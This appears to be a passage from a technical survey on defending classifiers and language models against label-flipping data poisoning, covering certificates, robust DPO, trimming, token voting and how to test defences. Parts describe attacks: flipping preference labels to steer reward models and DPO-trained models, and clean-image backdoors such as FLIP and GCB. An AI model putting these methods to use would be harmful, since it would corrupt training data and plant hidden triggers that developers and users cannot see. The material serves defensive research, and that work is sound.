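The larger restriction is that the CIFAR-10 network could learn only a linear function of its input features, despite its infinite width, because it had one hidden layer and no non-linear activation. With equal weights, it in effect compared a new image with the summed features of each class. This works only if the features already place images of the same class close together, and the model can't learn an exception for an unusual subgroup even when its labels are right.

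As with the earlier certificates, the proof needs features learned without labels, from images that the attacker can't alter. Mohgaonkar and colleagues used SimCLR again for CIFAR-10. For MNIST, they used RotNet, which learns by predicting how far an image is rotated.

For networks of finite width, the guarantee is only approximate. If the narrowest layer has w units, the network's output differs from the SVM's by at most a constant times

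ln w / √w

with a probability that approaches 1 as w grows. The expression is 0.22 for a width of 1,000 and 0.014 for a width of a million, so the gap closes slowly, and the constant matters. A prediction whose score stays only just above zero after the worst permitted flips might therefore change in a real network. The defender can avoid the problem by using the SVM itself in place of the network, since the certificate is exact for the SVM.

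### Bounding the parameters during training

Another approach certifies ordinary networks of any width, trained by ordinary gradient descent. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, keep a lower and an upper limit for every parameter, such that no permitted attack could push the parameter outside them. At the start, the two limits are equal. Each training step then widens the range as follows:

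1. For every example in the batch, the method bounds the gradient over all the parameter values that earlier flips could have produced, once with the recorded label and once allowing for a flip.
2. For each parameter, it adds up the upper limits for the recorded labels, then adds the n largest increases that flips could cause, where n is the flip budget. It finds the lowest possible sum in the same way.
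3. It divides both sums by the batch size, and moves the parameter's lower limit by the highest possible gradient and its upper limit by the lowest.

Suppose a batch has four examples, each correct label gives some parameter a gradient of −0.1, and a flipped label would give 0.9. If at most one label is flipped, the average gradient lies between −0.1 and 0.15. After a step with a learning rate of 1, the parameter is between 0.15 below and 0.1 above its old value. The calculation for the next step has to cover every value in that range as well as any new flips, so the range keeps growing.

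After training, the defender computes the range of each class's score over all the permitted parameters. A prediction is safe if the lowest possible score of the predicted class is above the highest possible score of every other class. The ranges can also bound the model's average loss or the success of a backdoor. For label flips, the method leaves the training procedure unchanged and, unlike differential privacy, adds no noise. Training with it typically takes less than twice as long. The proof assumes that the order of the data, the starting parameters and the training settings are fixed in advance.

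The ranges are often far too wide. The method picks the n worst flips separately for each parameter, although a real attacker has to choose one set of flips for all of them. It also lets the attacker reuse the full budget in every batch. In the running example, with batches of 256 images and a budget of 1,000 flips, it would have to allow for every label in every batch being wrong. The method therefore tends to give useful guarantees only with very large batches or short training, and its guarantees are weaker for problems with many classes.

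In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the width is unnecessary. They trained a ten-parameter SVM on 128 points and allowed one flip. The simple ranges had a total width of 339.7 and took about two seconds to compute. An exact calculation, which encodes all of training as a single mixed-integer program, reduced the total width to 15.3 but took 54 minutes. Trying every possible flip confirmed that the exact limits were as tight as possible. Exact calculations of this kind are far too slow for networks of practical size.

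On MNIST, Sosnin and colleagues first compressed the images to 32 features without using the labels. The simple ranges gave better guarantees than randomised smoothing against small numbers of flipped labels. Levine and Feizi's vote of 3,000 models gave stronger guarantees throughout, but the models took about 20 hours to train, while the ranges took a few seconds to compute.

The method looks more useful for judging whether to fine-tune on labels of doubtful quality. In one test, Sosnin and colleagues trained a network to tell normal retinal scans from abnormal ones, leaving out scans that showed drusen (deposits under the retina). They then fine-tuned only its last layer on batches of 6,000 scans, half of them with drusen. The fine-tuned network was guaranteed to be more accurate than the original as long as fewer than about 600 labels per batch were wrong (a fifth of the number of drusen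 scans), even if an attacker had chosen the errors.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues compared the ranges with ScaLabelCert on CIFAR-10, using linear models on the same SimCLR features. ScaLabelCert certified clearly more predictions, even though the gradient-trained model made only two passes over the data, which should have kept its ranges narrow. They also used the ranges inside EnsembleCert, raising the budget one step at a time until each model's certificate failed. For votes with few parts, this gave much higher certified accuracy than the one-flip assumption and didn't require infinite width.

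## Protecting preference labels for language models

Developers of language models buy preference labels, which differ from the class labels considered so far. An annotator reads a prompt and two answers and records which answer is better. The prompt, the answers and the label form a preference pair. With only two possible labels, a flip always swaps the better answer and the worse one. Many of the earlier defences also work on preference pairs, but they are still weak against flips concentrated on one kind of example. Certificates are harder to adapt, because a language model writes an answer one token at a time and each token depends on the ones before it.

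### How preference pairs train a model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model, which gives each answer a score. If r₊ is the score of the answer recorded as better and r₋ the score of the other, the reward model's loss is

−ln σ(r₊ − r₋)

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns the gap between the scores into the probability that a person prefers the first answer. The developers then train the language model to write high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, usually the version they started from.

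Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which dates from 2023, needs no separate reward model. For any reward, a formula gives the language model that best balances the reward against the penalty. Turning the formula round expresses the reward in terms of the language model's own probabilities, and substituting that into the loss above gives

L = −ln σ(z)

z = β · [ ln( π(y₊)/π_ref(y₊) ) − ln( π(y₋)/π_ref(y₋) ) ]

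Here y₊ is the answer recorded as better and y₋ is the other one. The language model gives an answer y the probability π(y), and the reference model gives it π_ref(y). β sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose β is 1 and training has doubled the probability of the better answer and halved that of the worse one. Then z is ln 4, so the model gives the correct order a probability of 0.8, and the loss is −ln 0.8, or 0.22. A flipped label reverses the sign of z in the loss, which rises to −ln 0.2, or 1.61. The gradient with respect to z has a magnitude of 0.2 under the correct label, which favours the better answer, and 0.8 under the flipped label, which favours the worse one. DPO is in effect cross-entropy with two classes, and here too the gradient from a wrong label grows as the model improves.

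### How many flips an attacker needs

Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, derived lower and upper bounds on how many labels an attacker must flip to turn one reward model into another of their choice. Their main results are for reward models that are linear functions of fixed features, where the labels affect training only through one weighted sum per feature. With 50,000 pairs and 2,000 features, many different labellings produce the same reward model, and an attacker who uses the one closest to the correct labels may need far fewer flips than an obvious attack would. Collecting more pairs therefore doesn't necessarily make the model much harder to steer.

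A defender can use the lower bound to work out which reward models an untrusted annotator could not produce with a given number of labels. However, the theory is idealised because it assumes that the attacker can change the probability of each label by any amount, which would take many annotations of every pair, and that training minimises the expected loss exactly.

In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) studied DPO for log-linear models. Such a model gives each answer a probability proportional to e^(θ·ψ), where ψ is a fixed list of features of the prompt and answer, and training adjusts only θ. In the example above, flipping the label replaced a pull of 0.2 in one direction with a pull of 0.8 in the other, a total change of 1. This total is the same whatever the model's current probabilities, so flipping a given label always shifts the gradient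 by the same vector β·v, where v is the difference between the two answers' features.

This makes it possible to count flips. Let g be the gradient of the total loss on clean labels, measured at the parameters the attacker wants. Training will settle there only if the flips cancel g. If every feature vector has a length of at most 1, one flip shifts the gradient by at most 2β, so an exact attack needs at least

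‖g‖ / (2β)

flips. Yang and colleagues also proved that no attack with K flips can reach the target exactly if

‖g‖² > B² · ( K + μK(K − 1) )

where B is the length of the largest shift and μ measures how closely any two shifts line up, from 0 for perpendicular to 1 for parallel. With K = 1,000 and B = 2, the flips can cancel a gradient of length 2,000 at most if μ is 1, about 635 if μ is 0.1 and about 63 if μ is 0. An attack is easier when many pairs push the model in the same direction.

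The condition is hard to use as a defence. It rules out one target at a time, and a slightly different model might do the same harm. Checking it also requires the clean labels. In a large dataset, at least two pairs will probably have nearly parallel shifts, which brings μ close to 1 and leaves the weakest form of the condition. If the condition fails, an attack may still be impossible.

### Robust DPO and random flips

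Suppose instead that each label is wrong with the same known probability ε, below one half, whatever the pair contains. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, adapted the corrected loss of Natarajan and colleagues, whose average over the random flips equals the loss on the correct label. With both error rates set to ε, it becomes

a · L(recorded order) + b · L(opposite order)

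with the weights

a = (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε)

b = −ε/(1 − 2ε)

At a flip rate of 10%, a is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, and b is −0.1/0.8, or −0.125. In the earlier example, a correctly labelled pair now has a loss of 1.125 × 0.22 − 0.125 × 1.61, or about 0.05, and a flipped one has a loss of about 1.78. The average of these, weighted by 0.9 and 0.1, is again 0.22.

The difference between the two losses in the formula is always −z, so at this rate the corrected loss is L − 0.125z. The correction adds a constant pull of 0.125 towards the recorded order, for flipped pairs as well as correct ones. As Chowdhury and colleagues point out, a flipped pair pulls harder in the wrong direction than it would under plain DPO. The method works because correct pairs outnumber flipped ones. With 100 pairs, ten of them flipped, and a model that gives every correct order a probability of 0.99, the correct pairs have a total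 pull of 0.9 under plain DPO and the flipped ones 9.9. The correction raises these to 12.15 and 11.15, and the difference of 1 is exactly what 100 correct labels would produce.

For log-linear models, Chowdhury and colleagues proved that the error in the learned parameters grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the fraction of preference labels that are flipped. Matching the accuracy of clean data then takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs, or 1.6 times as many when 10% of labels are flipped and 25 times as many when 40% are.

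They tested the method by training GPT-2-large, an older language model, to write positive film reviews from 10,000 pairs with 40% of the labels flipped at random. A separate sentiment model scored the reviews. Robust DPO averaged 0.99, the same as plain DPO on clean labels, while plain DPO on the noisy labels averaged 0.88. Conservative DPO, which applies label smoothing to preferences with positive weights such as 0.9 and 0.1, averaged 0.83, worse than no correction. Using robust DPO's correction to train a reward model for RLHF raised the final score from 0.78 to 0.94.

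Flips chosen by an attacker break the assumption that every pair is equally likely to be wrong. Suppose that 1,200 of 50,000 pairs concern one topic, and the attacker flips 1,000 of them. If the model cannot tell these pairs apart, plain DPO teaches it a probability of 0.17 for the correct order. With the corrected loss, the model learns 0.08 if the defender sets ε to 10%, and 0.15 even if the defender sets it to the true overall rate of 2%. Both settings make the model more confident of the wrong order than plain DPO does. If the attacker flips every pair in a smaller group, the corrected loss on that group has no minimum, and the model can keep lowering it by preferring the worse answers ever more strongly.

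### Distributionally robust DPO

Random flips also slowed the training of plain DPO in experiments by Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*. At a flip rate of 40%, lowering β did not restore the lost performance. They proposed a loss that doesn't require an estimate of the flip rate:

−β′ · ln( average of e^(−L/β′) over all pairs )

The new setting β′ is separate from β. If the model gives the recorded order probability p, then e^(−L) = p, so each pair's gradient has a weight proportional to p^(1/β′). At β′ = 1, a pair whose recorded order has probability 0.99 gets 99 times the weight of one with probability 0.01. A smaller β′ makes this ratio larger.

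This is a robust loss in another form. Over the whole dataset, the model that minimises it at β′ = 1 also minimises the mean absolute error, and a larger β′ corresponds to generalised cross-entropy with q = 1/β′. It therefore has the same guarantee on average as those losses, but at β′ = 1 the guarantee no longer holds once the flip rate reaches 25%.

The name can mislead, because distributionally robust optimisation usually trains a model for the least favourable reweighting of its data, whereas this loss favours the pairs that the model already fits. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) note in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* that a high loss can also come from a correct but difficult comparison. When the flipped pairs are easy to learn, the weighting strengthens the attack.

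### Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K

In that paper, Yang and colleagues designed two defences for log-linear models based on the fixed shift β·v. The length of the shift measures how much harm flipping a pair's label could do, and it is the same whether or not someone has already flipped the label. A defender can therefore rank the pairs by potential impact before training, and an attacker who changes only labels can't alter the ranking.

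Trim-K removes the K pairs with the highest impact, where K is the flip budget, and trains on the rest. It makes no attempt to work out which labels are wrong. Trim-K does discard data, but Soft-Trim-K keeps every pair and gives the one at rank j among the top K a weight of

e^(−(K + 1 − j)/τ)

All other pairs have a weight of 1. A small τ makes the method behave like Trim-K, and a large one makes it behave like plain DPO.

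Let N be the number of pairs, S the sum of the K highest impacts and δ the next highest. For any K flips, the gradient under Trim-K differs from the gradient of plain DPO on clean labels by at most

(Kδ + S)/N + Kδ/(N − K)

The first term covers the clean information lost through trimming, and the second covers flips among the remaining pairs. Suppose N is 50,000, K is 1,000, the top 1,000 pairs have an average impact of 1.5 and δ is 1.2. The limit is then 0.054 + 0.024, or about 0.08.

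Plain DPO has a smaller limit, with 1,000 flips able to shift the average gradient by at most S/N, or 0.03. The limit for Trim-K is always at least S/N, because its formula includes that term. Trimming improves the worst case only if the removed pairs would have pulled the model in much the same direction as the rest, so that the true value of the first term in that formula is close to zero. Yang and colleagues say that their theorem does not rank the methods.

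To limit the change in the trained model, they divide the gradient limit by μ_G, the smallest curvature of the loss in any direction that training can move. This requires several assumptions:

- The model is log-linear, with frozen features.
- K is at least the true number of flips.
- Training uses the whole dataset at every step, takes small steps and stays within a bounded distance of the reference model.
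- The remaining pairs differ from one another in every direction that training can move.

The curvature can be very small. With β = 1 and 384 features, as in the main experiment, it cannot exceed about 0.0026 if the pairs span all 384 directions. A gradient limit of 0.08 then allows the parameters to move by 30, too far to guarantee anything useful about the model's answers. Adding a penalty on the squared distance from the reference parameters increases the curvature but pulls the model away from what it would have learned from clean labels.

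### Results for trimming on three datasets

The main experiment used 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), a dataset drawn from Reddit, with 30% of the labels flipped, a rate Yang and colleagues describe as a stress test. They measured how much each model's probabilities over 100 candidate answers differed from those of a model trained with plain DPO on clean labels. Zero means no difference, so lower is better, but this does not measure how good the answers are. The targeted attack in the last column was designed to reverse what had been learned from the clean labels.

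| Method | No attack | Random flips | Flips of the highest-impact pairs | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Plain DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
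| Robust DPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Distributionally robust DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |

Robust DPO was the best method against random flips and the worst against the targeted attack, although it used the correct flip rate in both cases. It nearly quadrupled the damage from the attack, but anyone who had tested only on random flips would have chosen it.

Trim-K did very well when the attacker flipped exactly the pairs that it removes. The targeted attack spread its flips more widely, and Trim-K removed only 42% of them. Under this attack, trimming alone left the model further from the clean one than plain DPO did. The penalty helped most, reducing the deviation from 0.289 to 0.130, and trimming reduced it further to 0.118. Two existing methods for handling population shift did slightly better, at 0.103 and 0.107, but they deviated by about 0.09 even without an attack.

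The zeros for Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K in the first column assume a defender who knows there is no attack and sets K to zero. When the defender prepared for 48,000 flips and there were none, Trim-K deviated by 0.018 and Soft-Trim-K by 0.007.

A second experiment used 6,000 pairs from each of the SHP, Anthropic HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback datasets. It compared only the two answers in each held-out pair, so its figures are not comparable with those above. All the attacks were targeted.

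| Dataset | Labels flipped | Plain DPO | Plain DPO with penalty | Trim-K | Trim-K with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 5% | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| SHP | 30% | 0.110 | 0.043 | 0.126 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 5% | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.015 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 30% | 0.120 | 0.072 | 0.150 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback | 5% | 0.010 | 0.023 | 0.013 | 0.024 |
| UltraFeedback | 30% | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.077 | 0.030 |

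With 5% of labels flipped, the penalty did more harm than the attack. At the running example's rate of 2%, plain DPO would probably stay closest to the clean model on average, though an attack on one topic could still succeed. With 30% flipped, the penalty more than halved the deviation from the clean model on two datasets and cut it by 40% on the third. Adding trimming to the penalty gave little further improvement, and trimming alone increased the deviation on every dataset.

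A defender rarely knows the true number of flips. Yang and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels and varied the assumed budget from zero to 32%. Over that range on SHP, the deviation of Trim-K fell only from 0.039 to 0.036 with the penalty and rose from 0.074 to 0.089 without it. They also chose K by comparing each result with the clean model on 500 held-out pairs, which a real defender could not do. More than half of the chosen budgets were smaller than the true one, in which case the guarantee does not apply.

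These results apply to models that train only a linear function of frozen features. In a nonlinear model, the shift that a flipped label causes depends on the current parameters, so the ranking can change during training, and the loss may no longer have the curvature that the proof requires. Yang and colleagues began to explore this with a small network that had 32 inputs and eight hidden units. Their theorems do not cover that network, and a full language model is much further from the log-linear case.

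### Voting on every token

Partition aggregation needs no assumption about the model's form. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, split the HH-RLHF pairs into 20 parts and trained a copy of a language model on each part with DPO. The 20 copies generate an answer by voting on each token, and every copy continues from the text chosen so far. For each token, the voting certificate described earlier gives the number of pairs an attacker can change without changing that token. This guarantee covers changes to a pair's text as well as its label, but the starting model must be clean.

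The defender should assign each pair to a part using something that doesn't change when the answers swap places, such as the prompt, so that flipping the pair's label can't move it to another part.

A certificate for one token assumes that the text before it stays the same, so an answer is certified only up to the first token that the attacker could change. Ghitu and Wicker call this guarantee stability, and it is often stricter than necessary. An attack that changes the opening of a safe answer from "You should" to "To clean" breaks stability without causing harm. Their second guarantee, validity, is that the attacker cannot make the model produce a particular harmful text.

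Validity can hold when stability fails, because a harmful token may start with few votes or none. Suppose that nine copies vote to begin with "I", seven with "Sorry", four with "As" and none with "Sure". Changing one vote from "I" to "Sorry" produces a tie, so the first token is barely stable. To make "Sure" win, the attacker has to change at least six votes. Taking four from "I" and two from "Sorry" gives "Sure" six votes and leaves no other word with more than five. The Targeted Partition Aggregation algorithm computes this minimum for any chosen token.

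To test validity, Ghitu and Wicker used the less safe answer in each HH-RLHF pair as the harmful text. They assumed the model had already written its first part and checked whether the attacker could force the next token. The table shows the average number of tokens, counted from the start of an answer, that were certified with an ordinary vote.

| Model | Stability, 1 change | Stability, 5 changes | Stability, 9 changes | Validity, 1 change | Validity, 5 changes | Validity, 9 changes |
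|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 6.1 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 20.8 | 19.3 | 9.2 |
| Gemma2-2B | 5.8 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 20.5 | 18.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 6.3 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 25.4 | 21.8 | 8.6 |

Counting the votes with a run-off raised the stability figures to about eight tokens for one change. A collective certificate, which assumes that an attacker must use the same set of changes against all 100 prompts in a batch, kept the average validity figure above 21 tokens even for nine changes. However, this certificate only limits how many of the prompts an attack can affect, and doesn't guarantee protection for any particular prompt.

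The guarantee of validity covers only the exact wording that the defender checks. An attacker who cannot produce one harmful sentence might produce another with the same meaning, and nobody can list every such sentence. The budgets are also tiny, since a vote of 20 copies can certify at most about ten changes, or 0.02% of a dataset of 50,000 pairs.

In practice, voting helped against attacks far larger than the certificates cover, as it did with image classifiers. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data with an existing attack that makes a model mention a chosen subject, such as a company. In the worst case for a single model, the attack succeeded 48.9% of the time, compared with 5.7% against the vote, which was its highest success rate against any of the three ensembles.

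The main drawback is the delay and extra computation when the model is in use, since every copy must run and vote before the next token can begin. Ghitu and Wicker measured the delay in a separate test, in which 500 copies of a small model chose which external tool to call. They trained the copies on 50,000 ordinary examples of tool use, not on preference pairs. On a single graphics processor, a response took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Running the copies in parallel on enough processors would remove most of the delay but not the extra computation. Training only the last three layers of each copy let the copies share the earlier layers and made responses about six times faster, but accuracy fell from 67% to 54% and the median number of changes certified for validity from 249 to 163.

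The copies can also write several tokens each and vote on whole phrases, which reduces the waiting. However, votes are more likely to be split when the phrases are longer, because two phrases that differ by a single word count as different answers.

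## Testing a defence and choosing a combination

Robust DPO was the best of the preference methods against random label flips and the worst against a targeted attack. Tests on image classifiers show similar reversals, so a defence's accuracy under random errors is a poor guide to its accuracy under errors chosen by an attacker.

### BadLabel and the order of learning

The attack in *BadLabel* trains a network on the correct labels and tracks which wrong label would give each image the highest loss. It then flips the labels of the images where that loss is greatest. These images tend to lie far from the boundaries between classes and close to one another, so the wrong labels form clusters. On CIFAR-10 with 40% of labels flipped, the wrong labels had lower losses than the correct ones after five passes over the data. DivideMix and similar methods rely on the correct labels having lower losses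 early in training.

The table gives test accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10, averaged over the last ten passes, for ordinary training, 11 label-noise methods and the paper's own defence.

| Method | Symmetric, 20% | Symmetric, 40% | BadLabel, 20% | BadLabel, 40% | BadLabel, 60% | BadLabel, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.6 | 64.8 | 75.3 | 55.7 | 35.7 | 13.4 |
| Co-Teaching | 89.0 | 84.7 | 79.5 | 55.5 | 13.0 | 4.2 |
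| T-revision | 89.6 | 86.6 | 75.7 | 55.0 | 34.0 | 13.2 |
| RoG (generative classifier) | 87.5 | 74.8 | 85.9 | 64.2 | 35.9 | 8.6 |
| DivideMix | 96.0 | 94.7 | 82.1 | 57.7 | 16.2 | 6.1 |
| AdaCorr (label correction) | 90.5 | 86.8 | 74.7 | 54.9 | 34.7 | 11.9 |
| Peer loss (robust loss) | 90.7 | 86.9 | 74.0 | 53.7 | 34.4 | 14.7 |
| ELR (penalty on memorisation) | 89.4 | 87.8 | 81.9 | 56.5 | 30.5 | 8.7 |
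| Negative label smoothing | 87.3 | 84.2 | 74.0 | 52.5 | 26.7 | 3.2 |
| PGDF (sample selection) | 96.4 | 96.0 | 80.0 | 56.3 | 30.1 | 4.6 |
| ProMix | 97.3 | 96.9 | 94.6 | 44.1 | 21.3 | 7.9 |
| SOP (extra parameters for label errors) | 96.1 | 95.5 | 82.6 | 61.9 | 36.5 | 8.6 |
| Robust DivideMix | 95.3 | 94.7 | 91.8 | 86.0 | 73.3 | 25.2 |

With 20% of labels flipped, RoG and ProMix scored less than three points below their results with symmetric noise. With 40% flipped, only RoG and SOP scored more than two points above ordinary training, and ProMix scored almost 12 points below it. At 60%, nine of the 11 methods did worse than ordinary training. The lowest rate tested is ten times the budget in the running example, so these results don't show what 1,000 such flips would do. The attack was also designed against ordinary training, and one designed against a particular defence might do more damage.

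Robust DivideMix adds a step before DivideMix first divides the data. After a short warm-up, it alters each label vector y in the direction that raises the loss:

ỹ = y + λ∇L

The gradient here is with respect to the label, so under cross-entropy the step adds −λ ln p to each class's entry, where p is the class's predicted probability. The largest entry therefore moves from the recorded class to the least likely one when the recorded class is more than e^(1/λ) times as probable, which is about 7.4 times for λ = 0.5. If the network has learned a label confidently, the step changes it into one with a very high loss. Labels the network is unsure of stay as they are. Under BadLabel the confidently learned labels are mostly wrong, so the labels that still have a low loss are mostly correct. Later rounds use ordinary losses again, but the method accepts a new division of the data only if the losses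 separate clearly into two groups. With 40% of labels flipped, accuracy fell from 86.0% to 59.0% without the altered labels and to 51.2% without the check on new divisions.

The main weakness is that the right λ depends on the attack. The paper used 0.2 for ordinary noise and between 0.5 and 1.0 for BadLabel, depending on the share of flipped labels. With 60% flipped, lowering λ from 1.0 to 0.8 reduced accuracy from 73.3% to 50.3%. A defender would not know the type or rate of error, and the paper lists better tuning of λ as future work. Robust DivideMix also scored about ten points below DivideMix under 40% class-conditional noise. On CIFAR-100 with 20% BadLabel, it reached 64.5%, compared with 65.0% for DivideMix and 70.6% for RoG.

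### Label-only backdoors

FLIP, the backdoor attack of Jha and colleagues, succeeded 99.4% of the time with 1,000 flipped labels, whereas relabelling 1,000 randomly chosen images of the same class succeeded only 16.2% of the time. The table shows how FLIP's success (%) depends on the budget, the trigger and the victim's network. The first four columns of results are for ResNet-32, a 32-layer network, and the last two use the wave trigger.

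| Flips | Clean accuracy | Wave pattern | Patches in the corners | Three altered pixels | VGG-19 network | Frozen vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 92.3 | 12.4 | 28.4 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| 300 | 92.1 | 54.9 | 95.3 | 6.0 | 9.2 | 6.4 |
| 500 | 91.7 | 87.2 | 99.6 | 10.8 | 21.4 | 14.5 |
| 1,000 | 90.7 | 99.4 | 99.5 | 21.2 | 48.0 | 31.1 |
| 1,500 | 89.9 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 29.9 | 69.5 | 40.2 |

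A defence that did nothing would look successful if it were tested only with three altered pixels or only with 150 flips. The last column is encouraging for frozen features, but Jha and colleagues designed those flips for a ResNet, and an attacker who knew which features the victim used could design flips for those.

*Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a stronger attack, GCB, which chooses the trigger to suit the data. A generative network finds a variation that already occurs in the images, often in colour, and the attacker relabels the images that show it most clearly. Later, the same network adds a strong version of the variation to any image the attacker wants misclassified. On CIFAR-10, GCB succeeded on every triggered test image after the attacker relabelled 450 images, or 1%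 of those outside the target class. With 45 images relabelled, it succeeded on 98.5% of triggered test images.

Xu and colleagues tested five noise-robust training methods against GCB at this 1% rate, and against a version of FLIP with an optimised trigger at a 3% rate. Self-paced learning starts with the examples that are easiest for the network, and bootstrapping mixes the network's predictions into its targets. Perturbation-robust learning trains on altered inputs, and MentorMix combines mixup with weights on examples. All figures are percentages.

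| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy under GCB | CIFAR-10 success of GCB | CIFAR-10 success of FLIP version | CIFAR-100 success of GCB | CIFAR-100 success of FLIP version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6 | 100 | 78.2 | 96.7 | 64.9 |
| Self-paced learning | 91.9 | 100 | 9.4 | 78.2 | 48.8 |
| Perturbation-robust learning | 89.7 | 100 | 82.8 | 87.6 | 47.9 |
| Bootstrapping | 88.4 | 100 | 14.3 | 93.9 | 94.4 |
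| DivideMix | 92.1 | 100 | 24.4 | 86.7 | 64.5 |
| MentorMix | 89.9 | 100 | 35.6 | 92.7 | 80.3 |

Bootstrapping made the FLIP version of the attack more successful on CIFAR-100, but someone who had tested only that version on CIFAR-10 would have recommended bootstrapping or self-paced learning.

The attack is limited in practice because the attacker must run every test image through the generator and supply the image's true class. The experiments did not test the attack with a guessed class. The comparison also left out generalised cross-entropy and voting ensembles.

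Some other defences stopped GCB. Fine-tuning the poisoned CIFAR-10 model with sharpness-aware minimisation on 2,500 trusted examples cut GCB's success rate to 1.8%, with 92.7% clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a method that first learns features without labels cut it to 1.3%, but accuracy was 62.1% instead of 70.1%. GCB was not adapted to either defence.

### Attacking with knowledge of the defence

A useful test compares at least four models, trained with and without the defence on both clean and poisoned labels. If the undefended model resists the poisoned labels, the attack is too weak to test the defence. Dey and Islam found that FLIP with a patch in one corner succeeded only 32.4% of the time without any defence, so they drew no conclusions from it. The published success rate of 99.9% was for patches in all four corners. If the defended model trained on clean labels is less accurate than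 the undefended one, the difference is the accuracy lost to the defence.

Comparing a defended model with an undefended one also shows whether the defence does harm. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, attacked models that predict numbers, using poisoned examples chosen to be hard to detect. Some defended models did worse than undefended ones. These attacks changed inputs as well as labels, so the result is only indirect evidence about label flips.

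The attacker in the test should know the defence. Dey and Islam's best filter compared each image's features with the average for each class. When the attacker in the dog-to-cat attack chose label flips to evade that filter, the filter found only 1.4% of them, while a cruder filter that checked neighbours' labels found 58.5%. The attacker could hide 579 flips from the first filter but only five from the second. However, when the attacker had adapted to one filter, switching to the other did not clearly make the model safer.

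To test a defence that changes training, the tester can replace the ordinary networks inside BadLabel or FLIP with networks trained using the defence. The tester can start with the clustered attack, which takes less compute, using frozen features to find a group of similar dogs. Both suggestions are inferences from how the attacks work. If the defence does well against random flips but badly against the clustered attack, it probably depends on wrong labels being scattered or slow to learn.

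The tester should vary the number of flipped labels from zero to well beyond the expected budget. A sudden collapse in accuracy, like ProMix's fall from 94.6% to 44.1% as BadLabel noise rose from 20% to 40%, suggests one of the method's assumptions has failed. The tester should separately vary the budget that the defence assumes. According to Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, most defences for regression assume a known share of poisoned examples, and a wrong estimate can reduce accuracy even on clean data.

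### Measuring the damage

Average accuracy can hide a large loss in one class. Xu and colleagues found that FLIP lowered average accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.7 points but lowered accuracy on its source class by up to 13.3 points. Measuring accuracy for each class would reveal FLIP but not GCB, which lowered no class's accuracy by more than 0.5 points. The tester should also group the images within each class by their frozen features, because the clustered attack harms only one kind of dog. If one group's accuracy falls while the class average barely changes, the defence has failed to protect that group.

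To test a defence against backdoors, the tester plants a known trigger and counts how often the model assigns triggered images from other classes to the target class. The tester also needs a baseline from a model trained on clean labels, because even that model makes some of these errors. In Dey and Islam's tests, it classified 6.1% of triggered dogs as cats but only 0.1% of triggered trucks as deer. If the defended model's rate is well above the baseline and its accuracy on clean images is normal, the defence has left the backdoor in place.

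A defence is tested harder when the attacker relabels images as a similar class. Dey and Islam counted the images that an attacker could relabel while at least half of their neighbours already had the new label. They found 265 such dog images for the label "cat" and no such truck images for the label "deer". Part of the attack survived their filter on three pairs of classes, all with counts above zero. The only pair with a count of zero was truck-to-deer, where the filter removed the backdoor.

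Testers should judge a filter by the model trained on the data it keeps. On the dog-to-cat attack, a standard method called Confident Learning ranked flipped labels above correct ones 95.9% of the time, against 95.1% for Dey and Islam's filter. But when each filter deleted the same number of images, the backdoor succeeded 67.3% of the time after Confident Learning and 25.7% after Dey and Islam's filter. The ranking score covers all 50,000 images, but the model depends only on which few thousand the filter deletes. In another test, catching 45.0% of the flips instead of 28.4% changed the attack's success rate by only about two percentage points.

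### Trusted test labels and poisoned tuning

All these measurements need some labels that the attacker could not alter, preferably from people who did not label the training data. If a model makes no errors on n random trusted images, its error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 500 images, that is 0.6%. But a random set of 500 would include only about 12 images from the targeted group of dogs, and 12 correct answers show only that the error rate for that group is below 22%. Lowering that limit to 5% takes about 60 images from the group, again with no errors. Clean test images cannot show whether the model responds to an unknown trigger.

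An attacker can also influence a defence through its settings. In the clustered attack, a model that has learned the flips scores better on held-out labels from the poisoned data. A developer can check for this by tuning the defence twice, once on recorded labels and once on trusted labels, and comparing the two models on a second trusted set. If the model tuned on recorded labels does clearly worse, especially on one subgroup, the poisoned labels have probably affected the tuning. This check is an inference, not an established procedure.

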